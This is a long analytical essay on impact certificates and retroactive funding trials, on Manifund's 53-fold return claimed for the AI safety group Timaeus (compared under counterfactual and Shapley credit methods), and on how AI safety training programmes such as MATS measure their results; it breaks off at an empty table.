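At the median estimates, only one project was worth more than its investors had paid. This was a University of Maryland lecturer's course on rationality and effective altruism, which attracted 60 students instead of the expected ten. The judges valued its certificate at $7,500, and the whole reward went to an investor who had bought the entire certificate for $300. Even after Alexander and Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen decided to pay more for two other projects they liked, only three of the 18 made money.

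Alexander gave the trial four out of ten, mainly because he and Chen disagreed with the investors' choices. The investors put the most money, $8,000, into subsidising bets on an existing prediction market, and the judges struggled to see why this was useful. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts in the style of a newspaper, because its founder valued it at $20,000. The judges thought it was worth $6,000. The founder had built it with his own money, and in an ordinary grants round he could have asked for his costs and probably received them.

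The judges also disagreed with each other. One project aimed to set up an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges recommended relatively small payments, but the fifth recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median was $1,000. The project was unfinished, so the judges had to guess at its prospects, just as a grantmaker would. Alexander let the founder and his main investor choose between taking the $1,000 and waiting until the project ended, when he would pay up to $10,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed.

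Investors in research could wait a very long time for a retroactive payment. Project Hindsight found that undirected science could take 20 years or more to be used in a weapon. An investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year would need 6.7 times the original stake after 20 years, even if the research were certain to succeed. Retroactive funding is therefore better suited to work whose value becomes clear within a year or two, such as a forecasting tournament, than to most basic science.

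### The 2024 market

The next trial was part of Alexander's ACX Grants. Manifund, a charitable spin-off of Manifold that runs a funding website, ran the market. When the market opened, Manifund (2024) listed five retroactive funders that had expressed interest: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the next round of ACX Grants, and two funds that support animal welfare and the growth of effective altruism. Together they gave between $5 million and $33 million a year, so investors could hope for much more than $20,000.

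Alexander asked these funders to pay the amount they would have granted in advance, divided by the chance of success they would have assumed. If the Long-Term Future Fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50 percent chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 for the certificate if it does. Investors who put in the $20,000 and agree with the fund about the odds will only break even on average, since they receive $40,000 half the time and nothing otherwise. They get nothing extra for waiting or for the risk that the fund loses interest. To make a profit, they have to find projects that the fund has underestimated.

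A commenter on the announcement worried that investors would get all the gains. Suppose a project costs $1 and is certain to produce something that a funder values at $10. With an ordinary grant, the funder spends $1 and gains $9. If it instead pays the full $10 afterwards, it gains nothing. Defenders replied that Alexander's rule avoids this, because the funder pays, on average, the same $1 it would have granted.

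The reply works only for projects that the funder would have supported anyway. Suppose a project costs $10 and the funder sees a 1 percent chance that it will produce $100 of good. The funder would have given at most $1, so it rejects the proposal. An investor pays the $10, and the project succeeds. Dividing $1 by 1 percent gives a price of $100, which is the project's full value, so paying it leaves the funder no better off than if the project had never happened. An investor's judgement is most useful in these cases. The funder could pay less than full value to keep part of the gain, but investors would then need even better odds to take the risk.

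The market opened only after ACX Grants had given $1.35 million directly to 33 projects. Investors could choose from more than 50 of the projects that had not received grants. According to Manifund (2024), they invested about $50,000 in 12 of these, at prices that valued the projects' certificates at about $200,000 in total. Many of the most obviously good proposals had already received grants, and the remaining ones were so varied that investors found them hard to compare.

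The figure of $50,000 also overstates how much investors wanted to take part. Halfway through, the market was attracting little attention, so Manifund recruited 24 "micro-regrantors" to invest $500 each of one donor's money. The donor gave one of them another $5,000. Together they allocated about $17,000, roughly a third of the total. Manifund was pleased with their comments on the proposals, though some micro-regrantors disliked the pressure to seek a profit and others found the auction extremely confusing. Investors couldn't keep any profits, because the market paid out in credits that they could only donate to charity. If it had paid in ordinary money, US securities law would have restricted it to wealthy investors.

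The retroactive funders were due to make their awards in 2025. Near the end of *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which appeared that autumn, Alexander wrote that he had not "gotten to the impact certificates yet". He may have meant buying the 2024 certificates or opening a new market, so the remark does not show whether the investors had received anything by then. This uncertainty is itself a problem, because people will invest in new projects only if they trust that somebody will pay for earlier ones.

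Manifund ran two more trials at about the same time. The Manifold Community Fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects that improved Manifold or its community. The fund offered to buy the certificates every month, but their owners refused until the last round because they expected the finished projects to sell for more than the fund offered for the work done so far. The best projects had received no money from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. The other trial was an essay contest with $6,000 in prizes, where writers could sell a share of their possible winnings, but no investors took part.

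### Rewards without penalties

A market in credit also needs a reliable record of who owns what. A hypercert is a digital certificate designed for this. Protocol Labs, a technology company, describes it as a claim that specifies the work, who did it and when, as well as what impact it had and when. A funder can then check whether somebody has already sold the credit for, for example, a laboratory's work on malaria in 2025. But the record does not show whether the claimed impact is real. It also can't stop two necessary contributors from describing their work differently and each selling the full value of the same result.

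Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding* makes a good argument that paying for work after it is done would improve evaluation. When a foundation reviews a grant it has already made, both it and the grantee want a favourable review. A funder that hasn't yet decided what to pay would rather know the truth. The sellers would still want a flattering report, so the evaluator would have to work for the buyer or have a reputation to protect.

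Hypercerts also advises against retrospective funding where a project could do serious harm, citing a 2022 objection by Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (the researcher who had bought certificates in the Impact Purchase). Investors share in a project's success, but if it goes badly they lose at most their stake. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has an even chance of doing $10 million of good or $20 million of harm. On average it does $5 million of harm, so nobody should fund it. But if retroactive funders pay full value for successes, an investor who buys the whole certificate for $1 million will receive $10 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $5 million.

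| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | Payment to the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50% | +$10 million | $10 million |
| Failure | 50% | −$20 million | $0 |
| Average | | −$5 million | $5 million |

One remedy is for funders to judge a project by what it might have done as well as by what it did. They would then refuse to buy the certificate of a project that had risked severe harm, even if it succeeded, and investors who expected this would stay away. In his call for applications to the 2024 round, partly preserved on the archive page *Manifund*, Alexander said he would encourage the final funders to do this. He also promised to screen out such projects before they reached the market. He thought the risk was especially high in AI safety and the growth of effective altruism, and earlier rounds had avoided both areas.

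Screening is practical when one organisation runs the market and there are a few dozen proposals. It would be much harder in an open system where anybody can issue a certificate. Funders' restraint is also fragile, because a single rich buyer who looks only at results is enough to make the gamble attractive. People tend to underestimate a danger they have just escaped, so even a conscientious buyer may forget how badly a successful project could have gone.

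Manifund has offered two other replies. First, if investors can spend their profits only on charity, they have less reason to back something they believe is harmful. This removes the motive of personal gain, but investors who are too optimistic about a project, or who want the profits for other causes, will still fund it. Second, certificates for harmful projects could trade at negative prices. But somebody would have to pay a buyer to take such a certificate, and the people behind a failed project have no reason to do so when they could simply not issue one. People need a way to bet against a project even for its price to fall to zero. The Manifold Community Fund's automated trading system let people buy and sell certificates but not bet against ones they didn't own, and Manifund found that all of the prices were too high.

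### Shares in a charity

In 2026 Manifund proposed a model in which donors receive shares in a whole charity instead of a certificate for one project. Each share is a claim to a fraction of everything the charity has achieved and will achieve. Early donors can hold their shares as the charity grows or sell them to later donors. As an illustration, Manifund applied the model to past donations to five organisations, most of them in AI safety, and built a website that shows the resulting prices.

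The demonstration assumes that every charity begins with a million shares of its own and issues more in each year's fundraising round. By default, the new shares make up a fifth of the total in the first year (year 0), a sixth in year 1 and 1/(*t* + 5) in year *t*. Manifund chose a fifth because start-ups typically sell about that much in their first round. The fraction declines because an older charity has more past achievements that a new donor did not contribute to.

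Manifund's example is the fictional Widget Research Institute. In its first year it raises $200,000 from Aria, who gets 50,000 shares, and $800,000 from Ben, who gets 200,000. Together these shares are a fifth of the institute, which implies that the whole is worth $5 million. The next year, Charlie gives $1.5 million for 250,000 new shares, a sixth of the institute, which is now worth $9 million. Aria's holding falls from 4 percent to 3.3 percent of the total, but its value rises from $200,000 to $300,000. The value of Ben's holding rises from $800,000 to $1.2 million.

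It is no accident that the institute issued the same number of shares in both years. Manifund doesn't mention it, but a little algebra shows that the default rule always has this result. If a charity has *N* shares before the round in year *t*, it will have *N*(*t* + 5)/(*t* + 4) afterwards. Starting from a million shares, the total after year *T* is therefore:

1,000,000 × (5/4) × (6/5) × … × (*T* + 5)/(*T* + 4) = 250,000 × (*T* + 5)

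The total grows by 250,000 shares every year, however much the charity raises. Each year's donors therefore together own 1/(*T* + 5) of the charity, and the charity keeps 4/(*T* + 5). If the charity raises *D* dollars in year *T*, its value under the rule is *D*(*T* + 5), so every year's block of shares, including the first year's, is then worth *D*.

Suppose that the institute has a bad third year, in which a donor called Farah gives $100,000 and nobody else gives anything, and that it then recovers:

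| Year | Raised | Fraction sold | Value of the institute | Aria and Ben's shares (cost $1 million) | Charlie's shares (cost $1.5 million) | Farah's shares (cost $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | 1/5 | $5 million | $1 million | | |
| 1 | $1.5 million | 1/6 | $9 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | |
| 2 | $100,000 | 1/7 | $700,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $2 million | 1/8 | $16 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

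Farah makes 20 times her money and Charlie makes a third more than he gave. Rewarding a donor who supports a charity when everyone else has left makes some sense, since her counterfactual impact may be large. But the rule would reward her just as much if the institute had wasted her money, as long as donors came back the next year.

A donor's return under this rule is the amount the charity raised in its latest year divided by the amount it raised in the year of the donation. Manifund reports that the Long-Term Future Fund's 2022 donation of $343,000 to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, would now be worth more than $4 million, which means MATS raised about 12 times as much in its latest year as in 2022. An $86,000 grant made in 2017 to the organisation that became Lightcone Infrastructure was worth $6.5 million at its peak, because Lightcone's fundraising had grown about 76-fold.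 The 53-fold return claimed for Timaeus, another of the five organisations, was presumably calculated the same way.

The rule does not quite fit Manifund's own justification for it either. Manifund reasons that if a charity does $1 million of good a year for five years and then closes, a donor who gave $1 million in the first year for a fifth of the charity should break even. That would be true if the donor kept the whole fifth, but after five rounds under the default rule, the donor owns only a ninth, which is about $556,000 of the $5 million. If the charity also raised $1 million in its final year, the model would value it at $9 million, although it had done $5 million of good and was about to close.

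Manifund calls the rule a suggested starting point and expects charities and donors to negotiate their own terms in a real market. A sensible charity that had raised $1.5 million the year before would refuse to sell a seventh of itself for $100,000. Negotiation would therefore remove the oddest results, but the demonstration's prices and donor ranking come from applying the default rule to past donations.

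### What would the price measure?

Even with negotiated terms, the price would depend on how much later donors would give. Several readers objected that such a price measures how well a donor predicted other donors' giving rather than how much good the charity did. Manifund replied that the price is still useful, since large funders evaluate a charity before they give it more money. It would also like someone to estimate the five organisations' cost-effectiveness and let people trade on those estimates.

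The reply would be more convincing if a charity had many large donors who decided independently. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving is so much larger than other funders that a charity's price would often reflect one foundation's opinion. Lightcone's value in the demonstration has fallen over the past few years because Coefficient Giving reduced its support. A large donor can also raise the value of its own earlier grants by giving again. If Aria and Ben had given the institute the second year's $1.5 million themselves, their first donation would have gained 50 percent in value without anyone else having judged the institute. Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy individual donor, top the demonstration's ranking.

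Critics also ask who will buy the shares in the end. Investors in an ordinary company can disagree about its prospects, but its profits will eventually show who was right, and a dollar of profit is worth the same whichever company earns it. Charities have no comparable measure, so two donors could agree on every fact about a malaria charity and an animal charity and still disagree about which had done more good.

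Manifund answers that the stock market has no final buyer either. It argues that opinions of past work become more accurate with time, so if a discovery unexpectedly proves useful after ten years, its charity's price would rise then. It adds that a donor who cares about doing good might be happy never to sell. It has also suggested, perhaps not very seriously, that the last buyer will be a benevolent superintelligent AI. The argument about accuracy is reasonable for a discovery with visible uses, but opinions on whether a piece of AI safety research prevented a disaster might never converge.

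A commenter on *Certificates of impact* feared that people would buy certificates only to resell them to somebody more gullible, and proposed a rule to prevent it. Anyone could take over a certificate by offering more than its current owner had paid. The owner would get the original price back, and the difference would go to the person who did the work. If a blog post's certificate sold for $1,000, then $1,100, then $10,000, the writer would receive $10,000 in total and the first two buyers would break even. This eliminates speculation, but also the reward for spotting good work early. The price can also never fall, even if a celebrated result turns out to be wrong.

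Another reader asked why a donor would buy an earlier donor's shares instead of giving the money straight to the charity. Buying the shares gives the earlier donor money for new grants. This does more good than a direct donation only if the earlier donor will choose better projects than the buyer could, so the case for a market in credit depends on whether success at picking charities is mostly skill. A share price that mainly tracks fundraising is poor evidence of that skill.

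### Manifund's own verdict

After its three trials in 2024, Manifund wrote that it was less excited about impact certificates than before. Investors had shown little interest, and it had not found a case "where certs led to better funding decisions". By 2026 it had concluded that its original plan to prove the idea through small tests had not worked. Few people have the judgement of a good early-stage investor, and a small market isn't worth the trouble of running.

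Judging is expensive relative to the small sums these trials pay out. If each of the five judges in the 2023 trial had spent an hour on each of the 18 projects, at $100 an hour, judging would have cost $9,000. That is nearly 30 percent of the $31,000 the trial paid out, before counting the investors' time or the cost of building the website. The organisers of the Impact Purchase had the same difficulty in 2015 with a budget of about $1,000 a round. Larger sums would justify more careful evaluation, and Manifund thinks AI could now lower the cost of pricing unusual assets. But large funders have little reason to commit more money after small trials that did not improve on ordinary grants.

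Manifund still considers impact markets the best system it knows of for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, and would like to let people trade charity shares for play money or charitable credits. Few others seem as enthusiastic. In 2026 it offered to lead a session on the future of impact markets at a conference where Christiano and Alexander were both speaking, but nobody signed up.

It now suggests that many founders should set up an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose). Small funders could buy shares. Large funders could pay the company a prize for good work, or invest later at a higher price and let the early backers sell. Company law already covers who owns what and how to divide the proceeds, so nobody would need to invent a new kind of certificate.

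The suggestion solves the legal problem, but many of the best-known AI safety organisations are already nonprofits, as is Manifund. It also leaves the harder problems unsolved. Someone must still decide what past work was worth and be willing to pay for it, and shareholders still lose no more than their investment, however much harm a project does. A company's share price also rises when it sells more of its product, so shares would reward investors for useful research only if the prizes were large compared with the company's ordinary profits.

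## Who deserves credit for a safety organisation that grew?

Timaeus, the AI safety group with the 53-fold return in Manifund's demonstration, is a good case for comparing these methods because most of its funding history is public and several people who helped it start have written about how much difference their help made. Timaeus studies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how systems such as neural networks learn. In its first research programme, developmental interpretability, it looked for stages in training at which a network forms new internal structure. The founders hoped this would lead to tools for catching dangerous capabilities as they develop.

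### From $143,000 to $160 million

In 2023 the founders of Timaeus posted a proposal on Manifund for a six-month project to find out whether the programme was worth pursuing. They had no other funding yet but had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and to Lightspeed Grants, a similar funder. In August, four of Manifund's regrantors, people with a budget to give away at their own discretion, funded the project. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, puts their grants at $143,200. Timaeus announced its launch that October.

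| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Autumn 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 |
| 2024 | Manifund and SFF | Further grants |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $3.5 million |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million |

The organisations' own records mostly match this history. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus and another $29,400 through Lightspeed, all from Jaan Tallinn. The 2025 figure is harder to confirm. Manifund reports two grants from Coefficient Giving, of $2 million and $1.5 million. Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, lists two grants in January 2025 that total $1,557,000 (*Timaeus*, 2025). Together, these are presumably the $1.5 million that Manifund reports.

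In June 2026, members of Timaeus and the UK government's AI Security Institute founded a nonprofit called Resolution. Four of its seven founders came from Timaeus and three from the institute, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution. Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to the nonprofit, which Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported on July 10. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls this the funder's largest AI safety grant and describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Irving, but doesn't mention Timaeus.

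### Several claims to the same start

Timaeus's founders wrote in their 2023 proposal that the research programme "and its impact would not exist without us". A founder claimed less in a survey by MATS, the fellowship for AI safety researchers where Timaeus's director, Jesse Hoogland, had trained. The founder wrote that something like the programme would probably have come into existence anyway, "but we probably accelerated it by more than a year".

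MATS published this answer in 2024 as an example of its own influence, but "we" could equally mean the founders of Timaeus. The two statements may not conflict. The team in the 2023 proposal included Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician who first suggested the programme, which might well not exist without him. Murfet could have pursued it from his university post without Hoogland and his co-founders, but more slowly.

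Manifund makes two claims, the first of which is that the regrantors' money let Timaeus start sooner. Hoogland told Richardson that it was the first money Timaeus received for research, and that the team "could start months earlier than we otherwise would have". This is believable because the other applications were still pending.

The second is about leverage. Manifund (2025) writes that public comments by two of the regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. Hoogland was also "pretty sure" that the grant played a significant role in getting later money, but Richardson, who works for Manifund, thinks Timaeus would probably have received the other funding anyway.

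The regrantors' money may instead have displaced some of SFF's. SFF set its grants after Lightspeed had set its own, and took Lightspeed's into account to avoid overfunding anyone. SFF's advisers may have treated Manifund's grant the same way. To find out, someone would have to ask them what they would have recommended if Timaeus had still had no funding.

The claims also overlap because the same people appear in several of them. Hubinger supervised Hoogland at MATS, helped fund him as a regrantor and then advised Timaeus. Richardson considers this the ideal kind of regrant, because Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that other donors didn't. But if MATS takes credit for Hoogland's training and Manifund for Hubinger's judgement, both are partly counting the same working relationship. MATS thanks Open Philanthropy, SFF's speculation grantors and donors on Manifund for its own funding, so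 they could all claim part of its credit.

### Checking the 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with $32 million, or 20 percent of Resolution's grant. Dividing this by the $599,700 it counts Timaeus as raising in 2023 gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' stake would be worth $7.6 million. Manifund points out that this alone would more than pay back its whole regranting budget to date, $5.2 million.

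The arithmetic is correct under the default 1/(*t* + 5) rule in *Impact markets made concrete*, which gives every year's donors the same number of shares. Under that rule, the shares sold in 2023 are also worth $32 million. But Manifund assumes a constant "amount of impact equity sold" each year, which could also mean a constant percentage.

Suppose that Timaeus sold 20 percent of itself every year. The 2023 donors would start with 20 percent, and each of the three later rounds would reduce their holding by a fifth:

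20% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 10.24%

If a fifth of Timaeus sold for $32 million in 2026, the whole organisation would be worth $160 million and the 2023 donors' holding would be worth $16.4 million, about 27 times what they gave. The regrantors' part would be worth $3.9 million, which would no longer cover the regranting budget.

The 20 percent credited to Timaeus matters even more. Manifund calls it conservative, since about half the founding team came from Timaeus, but allows that Irving may deserve much of the credit. The return under other assumptions would be:

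| Amount credited to Timaeus | Same number of shares sold each year | 20% sold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Four-sevenths of $160 million, its share of the founders | 152-fold | 78-fold |
| 20% of $160 million | 53-fold | 27-fold |
| 20% of the $108 million base | 36-fold | 18-fold |
| 5% of $160 million | 13-fold | 7-fold |

The regrantors' stake has to grow about 36-fold to match the regranting budget, so Manifund's conclusion depends on which row and column a reader finds most convincing. If Coefficient Giving would have given Irving just as much without Timaeus, none of the $160 million belongs in the calculation. Excluding all of it seems too harsh, because Resolution's founders write that having worked together was one of their main reasons for joining forces.

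A more basic problem is that $160 million is what Resolution may cost, and nobody yet knows what it will produce. Under Manifund's method, a more expensive successor raises the early donors' calculated return. If Resolution could do the same research for $80 million, that return would fall by half.

A reader suggested a simpler reward, in which a charity that wins a large grant uses part of it to repay its early funders. Under this scheme, Manifund would have got its $143,000 back and could have spent it on another new project. Nobody would have to decide what share of Resolution belongs to Timaeus, but it would still reward donors for guessing what Coefficient Giving will fund.

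### The rest of the regrants

Manifund (2026) repeats the 53-fold figure in an appeal for its next regranting programme and argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value. Comparing one success with the whole budget, including failures, is a reasonable way to show this, but it works only if the success is valued correctly and the other grants did no serious harm.

The appeal describes several other successes. Regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and Manifund estimates a tenfold return from the money Apollo later raised. Manifund considers this grant less exciting because Apollo already had $2 million from other funders. A separate $7,200 grant paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

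These are mainly records of growth. A $190,000 grant for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models is easier to assess, because it paid for a specific set of about 3,600 questions that researchers now use. An evaluator could ask whether anyone else was about to write a similar test, but would find it much harder to say what Long would have done if he had spent those five weeks applying for jobs.

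Richardson's earlier review of the regrants is more useful on this point because it covers what other funders did. For example, two regrantors gave $9,000 towards a survey of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy then added $5,000 after a staff member saw the proposal in one of Manifund's posts, and other donors gave $12,000. The finished survey received about half as many votes from readers as the previous year's edition. Richardson would still have made the grant, but Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less sure it had been a particularly good one.

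### A stylised calculation

The example below uses invented values to compare the methods. Suppose that the work of Timaeus and its part of Resolution is worth 1 unit. Coefficient Giving is necessary. Either the regrantors or SFF could have paid for the early work, but without the regrantors it would have started later and lost 10 percent of its value. The value of each group of funders is then:

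- All three: 1
- Coefficient Giving and the regrantors: 1
- Coefficient Giving and SFF: 0.9
- Any other group: 0

Removing the regrantors lowers the value from 1 to 0.9, so their counterfactual impact is 0.10. Removing SFF changes nothing, so its impact is 0. Removing Coefficient Giving lowers the value to 0, so its impact is 1. The three impacts add up to 1.10.

For the Shapley value, we average what each funder adds over the six possible orders of arrival:

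| Order of arrival | Regrantors add | SFF adds | Coefficient Giving adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors, SFF, Coefficient Giving | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFF, regrantors, Coefficient Giving | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Regrantors, Coefficient Giving, SFF | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coefficient Giving, regrantors, SFF | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SFF, Coefficient Giving, regrantors | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Coefficient Giving, SFF, regrantors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
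| Average | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The regrantors' Shapley share is twice their counterfactual impact, and most of it does not depend on speed. If starting later did no harm, their counterfactual impact would fall to 0, but their Shapley share would fall only to 0.17, because they could still have replaced SFF.

Suppose that MATS was also necessary, because Hoogland would not have entered the field without it. There are 24 orders of arrival, and the regrantors add something only if MATS and Coefficient Giving have both arrived before them. In two orders they come third, after those two, and add 1. In six they come last and add 0.1, so their share is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.1)/24, or 0.11. SFF adds 0.9 in two orders, so its share is 0.075. MATS and Coefficient Giving split the rest equally, with about 0.41 each. The regrantors' share falls by almost half, though they did nothing differently and their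 counterfactual impact is still 0.10.

The assumption that either early funder was enough is doubtful. The regrantors paid for a six-month project. Timaeus (2024), in an update four months after the launch, reported that its money would last until October, and most of that money must have come from SFF. If Timaeus would have closed without it, SFF was as necessary as Coefficient Giving, and the figures change completely:

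| Method | Regrantors | SFF | Coefficient Giving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact, either early funder enough | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Shapley value, either early funder enough | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Counterfactual impact, SFF necessary | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 2.10 |
| Shapley value, SFF necessary | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Share of the money | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.983 | 1 |

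(The last row includes 20 percent of Resolution's grant and leaves out the grants made in 2024.)

The 10 percent is also a guess. It would be about right if the regrantors brought the work forward by six months and its value built up evenly over five years. Manifund thinks speed matters more than that. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research, and argues that starting a safety project three months earlier is therefore very valuable.

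But if Timaeus started a few months earlier in 2023, that doesn't necessarily mean Resolution also started a few months earlier. Resolution's founders think this is a good time to start partly because AI agents have become good at programming since late 2025 and AI models have recently made progress in mathematics. If those advances determined when Resolution began, Timaeus might have joined it on the same day even after a later start, but with fewer results.

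### What would a citation count show?

A citation count would show that other scientists noticed the research. Timaeus (2025) lists papers at several machine-learning conferences, including one that a leading conference highlighted and another that won a workshop prize. But Timaeus did much of this work with Murfet's group in Melbourne and independent researchers, and the first two papers in its 2024 update were mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus launched. Full counting could credit Timaeus with all of these papers, while fractional counting would give much of the credit to the university.

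Tracing the papers to funders would be harder still. Acknowledgements could credit Tallinn's 2023 money to Tallinn himself, SFF, Lightspeed, or Ashgro, the charity that received it on Timaeus's behalf, so a database might treat one donor as four. A count of papers would also miss the software Timaeus released for other researchers, its talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and the founding of Resolution, which is the whole basis of the 53-fold return.

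### Did any of this make AI safer?

Nobody knows yet how much the work is worth. In the calculation above, 1 unit stands for whatever that value turns out to be, and the methods only divide it up. Timaeus wrote in 2025 that it had confirmed predictions of its theory in small networks, but that this did not establish whether the understanding would improve safety. Resolution describes its research as a set of bets, "all of which could fail".

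The value could be negative. When it launched, Timaeus warned that progress in its field might help companies build more powerful AI sooner. If that harm outweighed the benefits, a Shapley share of 0.20 would mean a fifth of the blame for the net harm.

Even good research at Resolution would have to be compared with what the same people would otherwise have done. Irving was already working on alignment for the British government, where his team had run a £30 million research programme. Resolution acknowledges that the field is short of experienced researchers and that hiring them may make the shortage worse. It also hopes to learn whether alignment is harder than developers think, and to give a public warning if it is. Such a warning might be the most valuable thing it produces, but that would depend on whether the companies building AI listened.

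## Do AI safety training programmes know what they cause?

The director of Timaeus came to AI safety research through a training fellowship, and much of the field's money now funds such programmes rather than specific research projects. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports that the funder's capacity-building team gave more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include MATS, the course provider BlueDot Impact, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and many university groups.

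The usual argument for funding these programmes is their multiplier effect. Someone who spends a year on research adds a year of work, but if she spends that year persuading an equally able friend to make a career of it, she might add thirty. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* gives a more formal version, taken from growth economics. A field's output depends on how many researchers it has, how hard they work, how productive they are and how well the field matches them to projects. Only the number of researchers can keep growing, because the other three have a ceiling.

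Both arguments assume that the newcomer would otherwise have done something else. To estimate its counterfactual impact, a programme has to ask whether each participant would have entered the field anyway, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Suppose that 100 people finish a fellowship and 80 get jobs in AI safety. If 60 of them would have got jobs in the field anyway, the fellowship accounts for 20. If employers had other equally good candidates for 15 of those 20 jobs, the field may have gained only five people.

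The field gains more if the 15 disappointed candidates take other safety jobs that would have stayed empty, so the size of the gain depends on whether the field is short of people or jobs. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's hiring shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. She thinks the field mainly lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, junior researchers are the easiest people for employers to replace.

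### What the programmes publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no ties to any of the programmes audited what 17 of them publish about their results:

| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
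| Caveats alongside its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that discusses what would have happened otherwise relies on its participants' own opinions. Yet these programmes all score applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they already have most of what they need to compare the applicants they narrowly rejected with those they accepted. The auditor found nothing on job replaceability from any of the 17. 80,000 Hours came closest, reporting 15 headhunting placements where the employer hired someone it was not already considering.

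The best-funded programmes were less forthcoming about their results than AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. The camp was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, advertises that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such a role or explain how it counted. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, suggested that the camp sought and published an assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had little reason to. He is probably right, which means donors have been giving large sums without insisting on this kind of evidence.

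The audit covers only published evidence, and programmes may know more than they release. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps of about nine days, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and an attempt to allow for alumni who didn't reply. ML4Good chose its measures before surveying alumni, but not before running the courses. It had no comparison group, but said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

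### Asking the fellows

The 2024 survey of MATS alumni is among the better published evidence. Seventy-two people responded, or 46 percent of the roughly 157 alumni of MATS's first four programmes. About 56 of the respondents (78 percent) were working on alignment, either at an organisation or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the non-respondents were doing such work, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

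MATS also reports that for 78 percent of respondents, a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This must mean 78 percent of those who answered the question, since only 68 percent had published any alignment research. The result is hard to use because it combines the two answers. MATS would be responsible for about 23 percent of these respondents' publications if all of that 78 percent had answered "possibly" and meant a 30 percent chance, but about 55 percent if they had all answered "probably" and meant 70 percent.

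Thirty percent of the alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. The auditor considered this possibly the most significant finding in the survey, because people keen enough to work unpaid are also likely to have found another way into the field. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the question was about pay, and someone might work unpaid because no other programme could offer the same mentor. Seventy-two percent of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. The 30 percent figure is better evidence about the stipend, which MATS cut from $40 an hour to $30 for the following winter because of alumni feedback.

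A newer survey from the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and that their views on what MATS did for them are subjective. The bias towards successful alumni looks modest, at least for publications. Of the 63 respondents whose latest cohort was between 5.0 and 7.1, about 78 percent reported publishing something after the programme. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a separate tracker of alumni publications, which lists at least one for 73 percent of its 199 people from those cohorts. The tracker may include later publications than the survey, so the real gap could be somewhat wider.

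The second, more serious problem is that what helps participants may not help the field. When MATS asked how it had helped, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. New skills can add something to the field, but a stronger CV or a good reference may only help one candidate get a job ahead of another. It could still make it easier for employers to identify good people, which is worth something even if the programme brings nobody new into the field. Someone would have to ask employers how much this helps them.

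### Following people's careers

Arb did not rely only on what alumni thought. AI Safety Camp forms teams that work on a project for a few weeks under a mentor, and Arb looked up what 101 participants from three past camps had published before and after. It also surveyed participants from every camp, but only 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. The evidence supports very different estimates. The last column applies each rate to a camp with 100 participants that costs between $60,000 and $300,000:

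| Who counts as a new researcher | Number | Rate | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
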